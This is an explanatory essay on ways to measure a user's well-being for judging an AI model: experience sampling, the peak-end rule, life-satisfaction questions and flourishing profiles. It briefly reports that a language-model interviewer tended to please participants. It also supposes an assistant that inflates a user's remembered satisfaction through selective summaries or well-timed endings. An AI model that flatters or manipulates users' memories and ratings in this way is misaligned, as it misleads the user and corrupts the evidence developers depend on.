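These figures are much weaker evidence about individuals. The first is based on seven points, one for each day of the week, and almost anything that rises toward the weekend would match the poll fairly well. Both compare a group's smiles with other people's reports. The study doesn't report how closely a participant's smiles correlate with that participant's own ratings, which we would need to know before using smiles to follow Ruth. The network's 90.8 percent accuracy is for recognizing smiles, and people also smile out of politeness or embarrassment.

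The sample also missed everything people did away from their phones, because the phone could record only within ten minutes of being unlocked and with a face in view. Participants then reviewed their clips and could delete any they didn't want to share. The typical participant approved about 84 percent. If people tend to delete clips in which they look miserable, the remaining clips will make them seem happier than they were, a bias similar to the missed-prompt problem. Poh and colleagues expect a finished product to analyse the video on the phone without storing it, which would remove the need for this review.

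AI interviewers instead ask people to say more. In *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale*, Carmon, Bersch and colleagues (2026) built one for Descriptive Experience Sampling, a method the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed over five decades. A beeper goes off at random, the person notes what was in their mind at that instant, and a trained interviewer later helps them describe it. Few people can conduct these interviews, so studies rarely have more than ten participants.

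The team first had a language model read Hurlburt's transcripts and imitate him. It strayed from the moment of the beep, accepted vague answers and tended to please the participant. The researchers then gave it an explicit procedure. The model judges each answer on up to eleven qualities, such as whether it concerns the exact moment and whether a vague word like "thinking" means anything specific. It keeps a list of what is established, uncertain or ruled out, and treats new information as uncertain by default. Then it asks one question that presupposes as little as possible, such as what, if anything, was present, rather than what the person was feeling. It must not offer general praise or confirm the person's interpretations, and it must accept "I don't know".

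Hurlburt reviewed the model's interviews during development, and researchers tried the model on themselves, but the team has not yet compared its interviews with an expert's or with ratings on a scale. The interviews produce descriptions, which someone would have to turn into numbers before adding them up. For now, the model may be most useful for finding out what a rating leaves out, such as the party guest's worry about a medical test.

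### What an assistant could collect from one user

A willing user could probably put up with one week of sampling a month. Four prompts a day would match the limit Singh and colleagues chose. They should come at random times within hours the user sets, whether or not she is using the assistant. Each could ask how pleasant or unpleasant she felt just before the prompt, from −5 to +5 with 0 marked as neutral, and what she was doing. At half a minute per prompt, this would take her under 15 minutes over the week. One more question each evening would partly protect against missed prompts, and asking her to reconstruct a single day would show how she divides her time.

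The user should enter her ratings in a plain form rather than in the conversation, because she may be kinder to an assistant that has just helped her, and the assistant's wording may influence her answer. The imitation interviewer's tendency to please people suggests that the risk is real. She should be able to pause the prompts, see all her answers and delete them. Her diary can stay private, with only the times, activities and ratings going to the developer. The camera can stay off until someone has shown that a person's smiles track her own ratings.

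If Ruth answered prompts at the same rate as the participants aged 50 or over, a week of 28 prompts would give about 20 ratings. Based on how she divided her time that month, eight would come from studying, nine from other activities and only three from the evening chats. Three ratings are too few to tell much about how she feels during the chats. She could add prompts during the chats, as long as each of those ratings gets less weight in her overall average.

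## The case for how experiences are remembered

Asking Ruth how her month went takes one question, while sampling her feelings for a week takes 28 prompts. Her answer, which is her remembered utility, was 8, up from 6 for the month before, although her momentary average had fallen. Friends ask for the same thing when they ask how a holiday or a dentist visit was.

Much of what psychologists know about how people judge past experiences comes from experiments by Daniel Kahneman and his co-workers, who mostly saw these judgements as a flawed record of what people had felt. Anyone who wants to use memory as a measure has to start with the flaws they found.

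### Peaks, endings and duration

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short films without plots, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a surgical amputation. Each of the twelve test films had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times as long, and each student saw one version of each film. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each film, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

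The most intense moment of a film and its last ten seconds were enough to predict these marks well, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. When the researchers correlated the average of the two with each student's overall marks, the typical correlation was 0.78 for pleasant films (0.77 in a later summary by Kahneman and colleagues) and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once they had accounted for peak and end, the length of the film added almost nothing, with correlations of 0.06 and −0.02. They called this duration neglect. The students had noticed the difference in length, and on average guessed that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

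The fit was less neat for the unpleasant films, where the peak alone, at 0.76, predicted the marks better than the peak and end together. For a film of waves breaking on a beach, average feelings stayed positive throughout, but students gave the 100-second version 45 out of 100 for overall pleasure and the 29-second version 51. Only 16 students saw each version, so the gap may be due to chance. Still, the longer version should have scored much higher if students had been adding up their feelings.

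Patients at a Toronto hospital showed the same pattern with real pain. They rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and later judged the total amount of pain. Kahneman and colleagues report that this judgement had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, even though the length varied widely (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13).

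*QALYs versus Experience* (Kahneman, 2008) compares two colonoscopy patients. Patient A's procedure lasted 8 minutes and Patient B's lasted 22, and B spent more time in pain at every level of intensity. But A remembered his as worse, because it ended while the pain was severe and B's ended gently.

### Choosing the longer trial

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people act on such memories. Thirty-two male students held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while hidden pumps gradually warmed the water to about 15°C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, though less so for most of them. The students rated their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Given a choice afterwards of which trial to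 repeat, 22 of the 32 (69 percent) chose the longer one.

For 21 of the students, the pain eased by at least two points during the extra half minute. Their average was 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90. If we assume that 8.5 was also the worst pain they felt, the peak-end averages are:

short trial: (8.5 + 8.5) ÷ 2 = 8.5

long trial: (8.5 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 6.45

The long trial should therefore leave a milder memory, even though it contains all the pain of the short trial plus another 30 seconds. If the pain eased steadily, it averaged 6.45 over those seconds, which added about 194 point-seconds (30 × 6.45) to the total. Seventeen of these 21 students chose the long trial. Among the 11 whose pain hardly eased, the two peak-end averages were about equal, and five chose the long trial.

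The experimenters called the students' choice of the longer trial a mistake, and it violates the axioms behind total utility, which imply that extra pain never improves an episode. People who compare written descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always pick the short one. After thinking about how long each trial had lasted, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The students gave no reason for wanting the extra pain, and they all took their hands out as soon as they could.

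Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried to use the effect in *Memories of colonoscopy*. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The extension lowered average pain in the final minutes from 2.5 to 1.7 out of 10. Patients who had the extended procedure remembered less discomfort overall, 4.4 out of 10 against 4.9. Over roughly the next five years, 53 percent came back for another colonoscopy, against 48 percent of the others. This difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, their reasons for having the procedure and what the doctors found.

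Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong pain in this way, since the patient suffers more but judges the episode less bad. Asking for consent may not settle the question. Kahneman and Fredrickson's team expected that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory. But patients who had experienced both versions would probably choose the longer one again, and we normally trust the choice of someone who has tried both.

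### Later tests of the rule

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later judgements of the experience. Duration had essentially no effect on those judgements, but the plain average of all the moments predicted them about as well as the peak and end did.

Peaks, endings and averages tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell from correlations which of them people use. In the trial with 682 patients, average pain correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, more than either the peak (0.44) or the end (0.33). Someone who remembered every moment perfectly and took the average would also neglect duration. Duration neglect is therefore better established than the special weight of peaks and endings.

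The best evidence that endings affect how experiences are remembered comes from experiments that change only the ending. Adding one minute of pain rated 1.7 to 27 minutes averaging 3.7 lowers the average by less than a tenth of a point, but remembered discomfort fell by half a point. The measured difference between the two groups' average pain was also smaller than that, at 0.2 points.

The peak-end rule has also failed in some simple cases. An earlier study had found that people were less satisfied with a very good gift followed by a lesser one than with the very good gift alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three attempts to replicate this effect, with 988 people aged 2 to 97, none of which succeeded.

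It is also unclear how to apply the rule to something as long and varied as Ruth's month. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that the early experiments covered short episodes that people underwent passively, and that none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. In a mixed month, either the best or the worst moment could count as the peak. If Ruth's best moment was +4, her worst was −4 and her last day was +3, the rule predicts a memory of 3.5 using the best moment or −0.5 using the worst. The end could also be her last hour or her last week. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) had students report their happiness by text message during their holidays. The students' happiness in the most memorable or unusual 24 hours predicted their later judgement of the holiday somewhat better than the peak-end average did.

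An ending may also need to feel final before people give it much weight. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which people talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Those who thought they were meeting for the last time judged the relationship largely by how they had felt in the final conversation, while those who expected to continue another day didn't.

### Reasons to care about memory anyway

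People have to choose by their memories because they have no record of how they felt to consult. In *What to Do on Spring Break?* (2003), Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues followed 41 students on holidays averaging eight days. The students predicted how much they would enjoy the trip, rated it seven times a day during it, and rated it again from memory afterwards. About five weeks after the break, they said how much they would want to take the same holiday again.

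Students who enjoyed the holiday more at the time had a stronger wish to repeat it. But when the researchers put expectations, momentary ratings and memories into one model, only memories predicted the wish. This is striking because each student's momentary average came from dozens of ratings, which normally makes a measure more reliable. But the sample was small, and the students reported a wish rather than booking a trip. Students also judged both their memory of the trip and their wish to repeat it weeks later, so their mood or general attitude to the trip could have influenced both.

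The colonoscopy trial recorded whether patients returned for another colonoscopy. Of those who ranked the procedure as the worst on a list of unpleasant experiences, 45 percent returned, compared with 64 percent of those who ranked it as the least bad. Patients' pain ratings during the procedure didn't significantly predict whether they returned.

Good memories are also pleasant to have. The Association for Psychological Science quotes researchers who suggest that people go on holiday partly because anticipation and recollection last longer than the trip. A hedonist can count this pleasure, but only for the time someone spends feeling it. An eight-day holiday has 128 waking hours, at 16 a day, while a minute of happy recollection every day for a year adds up to about six hours.

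The philosopher David Velleman offers a reason to care about looking back that doesn't depend on later choices or pleasures. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he argues that we can't work out how well a period of life went by adding up its moments. Suppose two people each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happy ones. One divorces and finds happiness with someone else, while the other stays and builds a happy marriage on what the couple learned from their troubles. Even if the two lives are equally good year by year, Velleman thinks the second is better because the bad years contributed to the later happiness. Nozick's preference for rising happiness can't explain this, since happiness rises equally in both lives.

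If Velleman is right, momentary ratings necessarily leave out what an experience leads to. Ruth can't know during a miserable afternoon of practice problems whether it will help her pass the exam. She can judge that only afterwards. But the peak-end rule is a poor substitute for this judgement. The extra half minute of slightly warmer water improved the memory without giving the first minute any purpose. So a remembered rating may reflect what an episode led to or only how it ended, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

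Memory can also badly misjudge a whole period. Kahneman's lecture describes a study of people with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen for waste. Current patients reported moods about as good as healthy people's, but former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, remembered the period as terrible. If we relied on their memories, we would greatly overestimate how unhappy colostomy patients are from day to day.

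Kahneman had once treated total utility as the right measure of well-being. In the lecture he gave up that view and said researchers should measure both how people feel as they live and what they think of their lives. He took remembered utility seriously partly because it determines what people want next.

### An assistant that aims for good memories

Suppose an assistant could predict Ruth's feelings hour by hour and decide when each session ends. The table uses a scale from −5 to +5 for her feelings. It assumes that an hour without the assistant is neutral and that Ruth remembers each session by the peak-end rule.

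| Session | Feeling in each hour | Total utility | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chat | +3, +3, +1 | 7 | 2 |
| Shorter chat | +3, +3 | 6 | 3 |
| Hard problems | −1, −4 | −5 | −4 |
| Hard problems, then easy ones | −1, −4, −1 | −6 | −2.5 |

To maximize total utility, the assistant would let the chat run for a third hour and stop the problems after the second hour. If it maximized remembered utility instead, it would end the chat early and add an hour of dull, easy problems to the study session. Over a month, it would favor a few high points over steady contentment, because a second pleasant week adds little to the memory of the first. But a warm goodbye each night might not help much if Ruth expects to return the next day.

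The two aims conflict less when a better memory changes what Ruth does next. The hour of easy problems lowers her total utility by one point. Suppose it also makes her five percentage points more likely to study again, which is about the gap in return rates in the colonoscopy trial. Adding the hour is then worthwhile if studying again would bring her more than 20 points in the long run, since 5 percent of 20 is 1. An assistant designed only to maximize total utility would therefore sometimes have good reason to improve the ending.

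An assistant could also improve Ruth's memory of the month without improving the month. In the study by Wirtz and colleagues, students' expectations of a holiday tended to affect their memories of it, separately from how they had felt during it, so telling Ruth in advance that the month would be rewarding might be enough. A monthly summary that left out her bad afternoons might have a similar effect, so Ruth should answer the question before she reads any summary. The developer should also record how many hours each activity took, because the hours will probably have little effect on her answer.

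## The case for asking people how satisfied they are with their lives

Ruth rated her life satisfaction 7 out of 10 for the month before she had the assistant and 7 again for the month with it. In the second month, her studies went better, her friendships suffered and her average mood fell. A life-satisfaction question asks her to weigh all of this herself and give one answer. Her second 7 may mean that the gains and losses cancelled out by her own standards, or that a month of studying is too small a part of her life to change her answer.

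### The Satisfaction With Life Scale and the Cantril ladder

Psychologists often use the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three co-workers published in 1985. Respondents rate how far they agree with five statements, which Diener reproduces in *The Satisfaction with Life Scale*: their life is close to their ideal, its conditions are excellent, they are satisfied with it, they have so far gotten the important things they want, and they would change almost nothing if they could live it again. Each answer runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so the total runs from 5 to 35. The University of Salford's *Satisfaction with Life Scale* labels totals of 5 to 9 "extremely dissatisfied" and 31 to 35 "extremely satisfied".

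If Ruth answers 5, 5, 6, 4 and 3, she scores 23. That is somewhat below the average of 27.0 (standard deviation 5.2) among 4,999 residents of Leipzig, reported in *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues, 2025).

Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)* notes that the statements set no time frame, and the last two look back over the respondent's whole life. An assistant can't change what Ruth had achieved by last year, so those two answers will probably change slowly. In Leipzig, changes in the answer about living one's life over had a correlation of only 0.39 with changes in the other four answers, while the same correlation for each of the other answers was at least 0.56.

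The Cantril ladder is a single question. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best) and say which step they are on now. According to Replication Index's *Subjective Wellbeing*, a set of chapter summaries by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, researchers first used the ladder to compare countries in the 1960s, and the Gallup World Poll now uses it in more than 140 countries. It takes a few seconds to answer but has only 11 possible scores, compared with 31 for Diener's scale.

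### Letting people use their own standards

These questions are philosophically appealing because they let the person decide what matters. Anyone who adds up Ruth's pleasure and sense of purpose has to decide how much each one counts, and anyone who draws up a flourishing profile has to decide what to include in it. Ruth makes both decisions herself when she judges her life as a whole.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner defended a theory of this kind in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). On his account, people are happy when they feel fulfilled and judge that their lives meet their own standards. Well-being is this kind of happiness, as long as it is authentic, which for Sumner means informed and autonomous.

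Sumner's example of uninformed happiness is a woman who trusts an unfaithful partner for years. During that time, she would say her life is going well. Once she learns the truth, she will probably see those years as a waste, but she might decide that the good times were worth having, and Sumner leaves that judgement to her. The autonomy requirement addresses people whose standards aren't really their own, perhaps because years of deprivation have taught them to expect very little.

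Even if Sumner is right, a high score is only evidence of well-being. Flattery could raise Ruth's satisfaction as well as her momentary ratings. Schimmack writes on Replication Index that Sumner influenced him when he and Diener treated life satisfaction as the ultimate measure of well-being. He now thinks that no single concept of well-being is definitive, and that feelings and life satisfaction are separate indicators.

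Kahneman came to take life satisfaction seriously for a different reason. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he said he left happiness research partly because people don't seem to want to maximize their momentary happiness. They want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, which "leads in completely different directions". According to The Dish's *The Story Of Happiness* (2011), people tend to be happy if they spend a lot of time with people they love, and satisfied if they achieve conventional goals such as a high income and a stable marriage.

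People can pursue things that are bad for them, though, so this is weak evidence that satisfaction is what makes a life good. Their preferences also differ. When Dolan asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics to choose, about 60 percent preferred high life satisfaction and 40 percent preferred to be happy day to day. In an interview that The Dish quotes, Kahneman said he still counts feelings as well as satisfaction because two people can be equally satisfied with their lives while one of them is almost always smiling.

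### Haybron's objection

The philosopher Dan Haybron, in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), doubts that satisfaction reflects even how well people are doing by their own standards. Someone who knows exactly how her life is going still has to decide how good is good enough, and the facts about her life don't determine that, so her answer is partly arbitrary. Ruth could reasonably answer 5 because most of her friends passed their exams years ago, 7 because she is about where she hoped to be, or 9 because her grandparents left school at twelve.

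Haybron also argues that people can have ethical reasons to adopt an attitude of satisfaction with their lives. Some think they should be grateful for what they have, while others think contentment is complacent. Two people could therefore agree that their lives are going equally badly and still report very different levels of satisfaction. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was miserable for long stretches, reportedly said just before he died that he had had a wonderful life. He may have been expressing gratitude more than judging how well his life had gone.

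This is a strong objection to comparing Ruth with her neighbour. It is weaker if we only compare Ruth with herself, because an arbitrary standard does no harm as long as she keeps using it. But her standard may change, and an assistant could easily influence it. If the assistant reminds her every evening how lucky she is, her score may rise even though nothing she used to complain about has improved. Gratitude could well be good for her, but a developer who sees only the score can't tell whether it rose because she is more grateful or because she has a better job or more friends.

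### Mood and the weather

Schwarz and Strack (1999) argued in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that people mostly don't think about their lives before they answer, although Haybron assumes they at least do that. People stop searching their memories as soon as they feel sure enough of an answer, so they rely on whatever comes to mind first, including their current mood. In one of Schwarz's studies, finding a dime raised people's satisfaction with their lives for a while.

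The best-known evidence comes from two experiments that Schwarz and Clore published in 1983 in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one, which they describe in *Mood as Information* (2003), 61 students sat in a small soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail. Students who recalled sad events reported lower life satisfaction, unless they had been told that the room tended to make people tense and depressed and so could blame it for their mood.

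In the other experiment, an interviewer phoned 84 students, either on the first sunny days of spring or several days into a rainy spell. Students called on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives than those called on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their mood as information about their lives until they notice another explanation for it.

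The difference between sunny and rainy days was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that this is larger than the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed, which is about 1.5 points. The students were split across two kinds of weather and three versions of the interview, so each group had only about 14 students and the estimate was very imprecise.

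Much larger studies have found little or nothing. Lucas and Lawless analysed answers from about a million Americans and found no effect of weather on life satisfaction, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. Feddersen and colleagues used about 90,000 answers from an Australian survey and found an effect they called robust and compared to acquiring a mild disability. Simonsohn describes the same effect as basically zero. Both descriptions could be fair if a mild disability lowers people's answers only slightly, since a sample of that size can reveal a very small difference. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, also found a statistically significant effect in Canada, larger for women and for people in poor health.

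One reason for these weak results is that weather barely changes most people's mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, reviews several studies of this, including one of 1,233 Germans in which the weather explained very little of the daily variation in mood. But some people can be more sensitive to weather than the average suggests. PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier?* reports on a large study in which the life satisfaction of people who worked outdoors, such as farmers, depended more on that day's sunshine.

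Schwarz objected that his experiments were about mood, which the large weather surveys didn't measure. Yap and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with nine experiments that tried to change people's life satisfaction by changing their mood. Most found no significant effect, and the effects were generally much smaller than those from 1983. Mood probably affects answers a little. Ruth can reduce its effect by answering on several days and averaging the results. Her momentary ratings from the same days would also show whether she was unusually cheerful or gloomy.

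### Question order and the focusing illusion

An earlier question can also bring something to mind. In *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987) asked 180 students how happy they were with their dating and with life in general. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.16 when the general question came first, but 0.55 when the dating question did. Schwarz and Strack report that a study of married people found a similar pattern for satisfaction with marriage.

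| Specific question | General question first | Specific question first | Specific question first, both introduced together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness with dating | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Satisfaction with marriage | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The last column shows that the correlations fell again when the researchers announced both questions at the start, apparently because people don't like to repeat themselves. If a friend asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", most people take the second question to be about the children. In the same way, respondents who had just described their marriage took "life" to mean the rest of their life.

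*Priming and communication*, published by Strack, Martin and Schwarz in 1988, covered 360 students. In its most famous result, how often students went on dates had a correlation of −0.12 with life satisfaction when they were asked about life satisfaction first, and 0.66 when they were asked about dating first. Bet On It's *Grist for Arnold's Mill* quotes Kahneman and co-authors, who saw this as an example of the focusing illusion, in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Schkade and Kahneman gave another example in 1998. Students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied, probably because the comparison made them think about the climate.

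In the 1987 experiment, the order of the questions didn't significantly change the students' average reported happiness. That is reassuring for a national survey but less so for Ruth, because a question about dating may raise the answers of people whose dating is going well and lower everybody else's without changing the average.

Other researchers have found much weaker order effects, according to Replication Index, which cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi. Many Labs 2, which repeated well-known experiments in dozens of laboratories, tested this one on more than 7,000 people and found a slightly lower correlation when the specific question came first. Even in the original study of married people, also asking about work and leisure reduced the correlation for marriage from 0.67 to 0.46, because respondents then had more than their marriage in mind.

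Life-satisfaction scores are also fairly stable over weeks, which would be surprising if people made them up from passing thoughts. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* makes this point against Schwarz and Strack. Stable answers can still be wrong, however, because a person who rates everything favorably will do so every month. According to Replication Index, this halo bias is a more serious threat than mood. A constant bias matters less when we track one person, since it drops out when we subtract one month's score from the next.

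Large surveys ask their questions in a fixed order, and respondents were doing something unrelated beforehand. Neither is true when an assistant asks about life satisfaction at the end of a chat. If Ruth has just spent an hour discussing her exam worries, they may dominate her answer, or she may leave them out because she has already told the assistant about them. A separate form that asks about overall life satisfaction first would avoid most of this problem.

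### One conversation in a whole life

Even a perfectly careful answer would tell a developer very little about a single conversation. Suppose that Ruth's overall satisfaction is the average of her satisfaction with eight parts of her life, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Thirty conversations over a month raise her satisfaction with her studies by 2 points and change nothing else. Her overall satisfaction rises by 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25 points, which is less than 0.01 points per conversation. At that rate, it would take 120 conversations to raise it by one point, and she might keep answering 7 until then.

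A developer can detect smaller effects by comparing large groups of users. In the Australian survey, life satisfaction had a standard deviation of 1.52. With the same spread, an experiment would need about 580 users in each of two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points. The effect of one conversation is a thirtieth as large, so detecting it would require 900 times as many users, or about 520,000 per group. Some companies have that many users, but the result would still be only an average across users.

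This makes life satisfaction a poor signal for training on individual answers. It works better for comparing versions of an assistant over months. If one user's overall score keeps falling, that is still a reason to find out what is wrong.

### Satisfaction with parts of life

Asking Ruth how satisfied she is with her studies would make the effect much easier to detect. In the example, that rating rises by 2 points, eight times as much as her overall satisfaction. So with the same spread of answers, an experiment would need only about ten users in each group.

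Housing provides some evidence for this. People who move to a better home become more satisfied with their housing, and the improvement can last, but their overall life satisfaction often changes little. Schimmack argues that people stop noticing their home in daily life, so they give it too little weight when they judge their lives as a whole. If he is right, a question about overall life satisfaction can miss a real improvement because people overlook it, not because it is small.

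Answers to specific questions may also be less affected by passing influences. Overcoming Bias' *Happy Weather* describes an Australian study in which the weather was related to overall life satisfaction, but not to satisfaction with work, finances, home, health or free time. But context can distort specific ratings too. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room before answering. The pleasant room raised their overall well-being but lowered their satisfaction with their housing, presumably because their homes looked worse by comparison. An assistant that is always patient and available could similarly make Ruth less satisfied with her friends, even if they treat her the same as before.

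A developer who asks only about the part of life the assistant is meant to help will also miss the harm it does elsewhere. Ruth's form should therefore cover her friendships and health as well as her studies. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* describes a German questionnaire that covers eight areas of life, including family, work and health. Respondents rate how important each area is to them and how satisfied they are with it.

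The importance ratings let Ruth supply her own weights. Suppose she rates the importance of her studies as 4 out of 5 and her friendships as 5. If her satisfaction with her studies rises by 2 points and with her friendships falls by 2, multiplying each change by its importance gives 8 − 10 = −2, a small net loss. But the focusing illusion can affect these ratings too. In the week before the exam, she might rate her studies 5 and her friendships 4, and the same two changes would then count as a small net gain.

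## The case for scoring several parts of a good life separately

Ruth rated how much her studies and friendships mattered to her, and swapping a 4 and a 5 in those ratings turned a small net loss into a small net gain. A flourishing profile avoids this problem, at least at first, by keeping a separate score for each part of her life. It also covers areas such as meaning, health and character, even if she would not think of them when judging her life as a whole.

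### Four questionnaires

The PERMA-Profiler measures the five parts of well-being on Seligman's list, whose initials spell PERMA. Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, started with more than 700 candidate questions and kept three for each part. The relationship questions ask how much help people get when they need it, how loved they feel and how satisfied they are with their personal relationships. If Ruth answers 7, 5 and 3 out of 10, her relationship score is the average, 5. Eight further questions cover negative emotions, physical health, loneliness and overall happiness. Of these, only the happiness question counts toward the overall score, so that score wouldn't directly change if Ruth became lonelier and less healthy.

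The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele (2017) proposed a shorter measure in *On the promotion of human flourishing*, with two questions in each of six domains. He took most of the questions from existing surveys but had to write the two on character himself. One asks whether respondents always act to promote good, even in difficult situations, and the other asks whether they can always give up some happiness now for more later. He regards money as a means and not an end, so he offers one total without it, from 0 to 100, and another with it, from 0 to 120. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers often convert these totals to averages from 0 to 10 and look at each domain's average as well.

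The psychologist Carol Ryff drew on Greek philosophy and theories of personal development to design her well-being scales. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements about themselves, and agreeing with some statements lowers the score. The scales don't measure pleasant feelings, so a cheerful person with no wish to grow or change could score poorly on personal growth.

Diener's Flourishing Scale, which Carepatron's *Flourishing Scale* reproduces in part, has only eight statements, including ones about having supportive relationships and being respected. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7 and add up the ratings. The scale covers several parts of life but produces a single number, and anyone who wants a separate score for each part has to base it on one answer.

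| Questionnaire | Parts of life | Questions | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERMA-Profiler | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment; also negative emotion, health, loneliness | 23 | 0 to 10 for each part, plus an overall average |
| VanderWeele's measure | Happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships, financial stability | 12 | 0 to 10 for each question, then a total or average |
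| Ryff's scales | Self-acceptance, relationships, autonomy, managing everyday life, purpose, personal growth | 18 to 120, depending on the version | One for each part |
| Flourishing Scale | Purpose, relationships, engagement, helping others, competence, being a good person, optimism, respect | 8 | One total, 8 to 56 |

### What a total can hide

The slight rise in Ruth's average flourishing score gives her no reason to change anything, but the drop in her relationship score suggests that she should look at how she spends her evenings. Butler and Kern similarly point out that a counsellor can work on a low relationship score, while a low total doesn't show where to start. Seligman and his co-authors compare a profile of separate scores to a car's dashboard, which has a speedometer and a fuel gauge instead of one dial for the car's overall condition.

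VanderWeele argues that some losses don't show up in life satisfaction. A person can feel satisfied with life while having no meaningful relationships or depending entirely on narcotics, and few people would call that flourishing. He concedes that for summarizing psychological state alone, life satisfaction may be better than a composite score because it lets people set their own weights. His case for a broader measure therefore rests mainly on health and character. But he measures character by asking people about their own, so a conscientious person who hesitates to say she *always* promotes good may score lower than a complacent person who gives himself a 10.

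A profile also requires less agreement about what well-being is. VanderWeele chose his first five domains because people generally value each as an end in itself and nearly everyone wants them. A hedonist can accept close relationships as a source of pleasure, and a desire theorist as something most people want. Harvard University's booklet on flourishing describes the domains as common ground rather than a full account, and says that any measure will be partial. But people who agree that health and relationships both matter can still disagree about how much weight to give each.

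The most serious empirical objection is that the separate scores may all measure nearly the same thing. In *Measuring well-being: A comparison of subjective well-being and PERMA*, Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017) asked 517 American adults the PERMA questions and questions about life satisfaction, positive feelings and negative feelings. They estimated a correlation of 0.98 between the common factor behind the five PERMA scores and the common factor behind the other three. When they looked for groups of people with different profiles, they found only groups that scored high, low or in the middle on everything.

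This is good evidence against using PERMA's total as if it measured something new, but weaker evidence against using the separate scores, which overlap much less. Among the roughly 32,000 people in Butler and Kern's later samples, engagement and relationships correlated at only 0.46, though meaning and accomplishment reached 0.78. Both studies compared people with one another, so they don't show whether Ruth's own scores rise and fall together.

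### How the weights decide the answer

Sooner or later, a developer who has to choose between two versions of an assistant will want to know which is better overall. Suppose an invented user, Daniel, spends three months using an assistant to organize volunteering and exercise. His relationship score falls by 1.0, his meaning score rises by 0.8 and his health score rises by 0.4. If all three count equally, he is slightly better off:

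(−1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 3 ≈ +0.07

If relationships count twice as much as each of the others, he is worse off:

(2 × −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = −0.2

The two results come from the same answers. The change is exactly zero when relationships count 1.2 times as much as each of the other parts, so any greater weight on relationships produces a loss. A reader who sees only "+0.07" can't tell that a small change in the weights would turn the gain into a loss, or that Daniel has lost a full point on relationships.

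A designer can also change the weights without appearing to set any, by splitting one part of well-being into several scores. If the questionnaire had separate scores for friends and family, and both fell by 1.0, a plain average of the four scores would fall by 0.2, the same result as counting relationships double. Splitting up meaning and health instead would make the result look better. A developer can guard against this by fixing the list of scores and their weights before seeing any results, and by publishing the separate scores along with the total.

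VanderWeele adds up his domain scores without weighting them because he sees no clear way to choose weights. He admits this is inadequate, since money probably matters more to people below the poverty line than to people well above it. Equal weights are at least easy to understand and hard to adjust later, but they imply that one point of health is worth one point of character to everyone.

Another option is to estimate the weights from people's choices. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues did this in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012). They compiled a long list of aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that would affect those aspects differently. From the choices, they estimated how much a small improvement in each aspect was worth relative to the others. Happiness and life satisfaction got high weights, but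 so did family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values. In a summary for the World Economic Forum (2015), Benjamin, Heffetz and their co-authors doubted that any list as short as the one Britain's statistics office had added to a national survey was enough. Its four questions covered life satisfaction, happiness, anxiety and whether people find what they do worthwhile.

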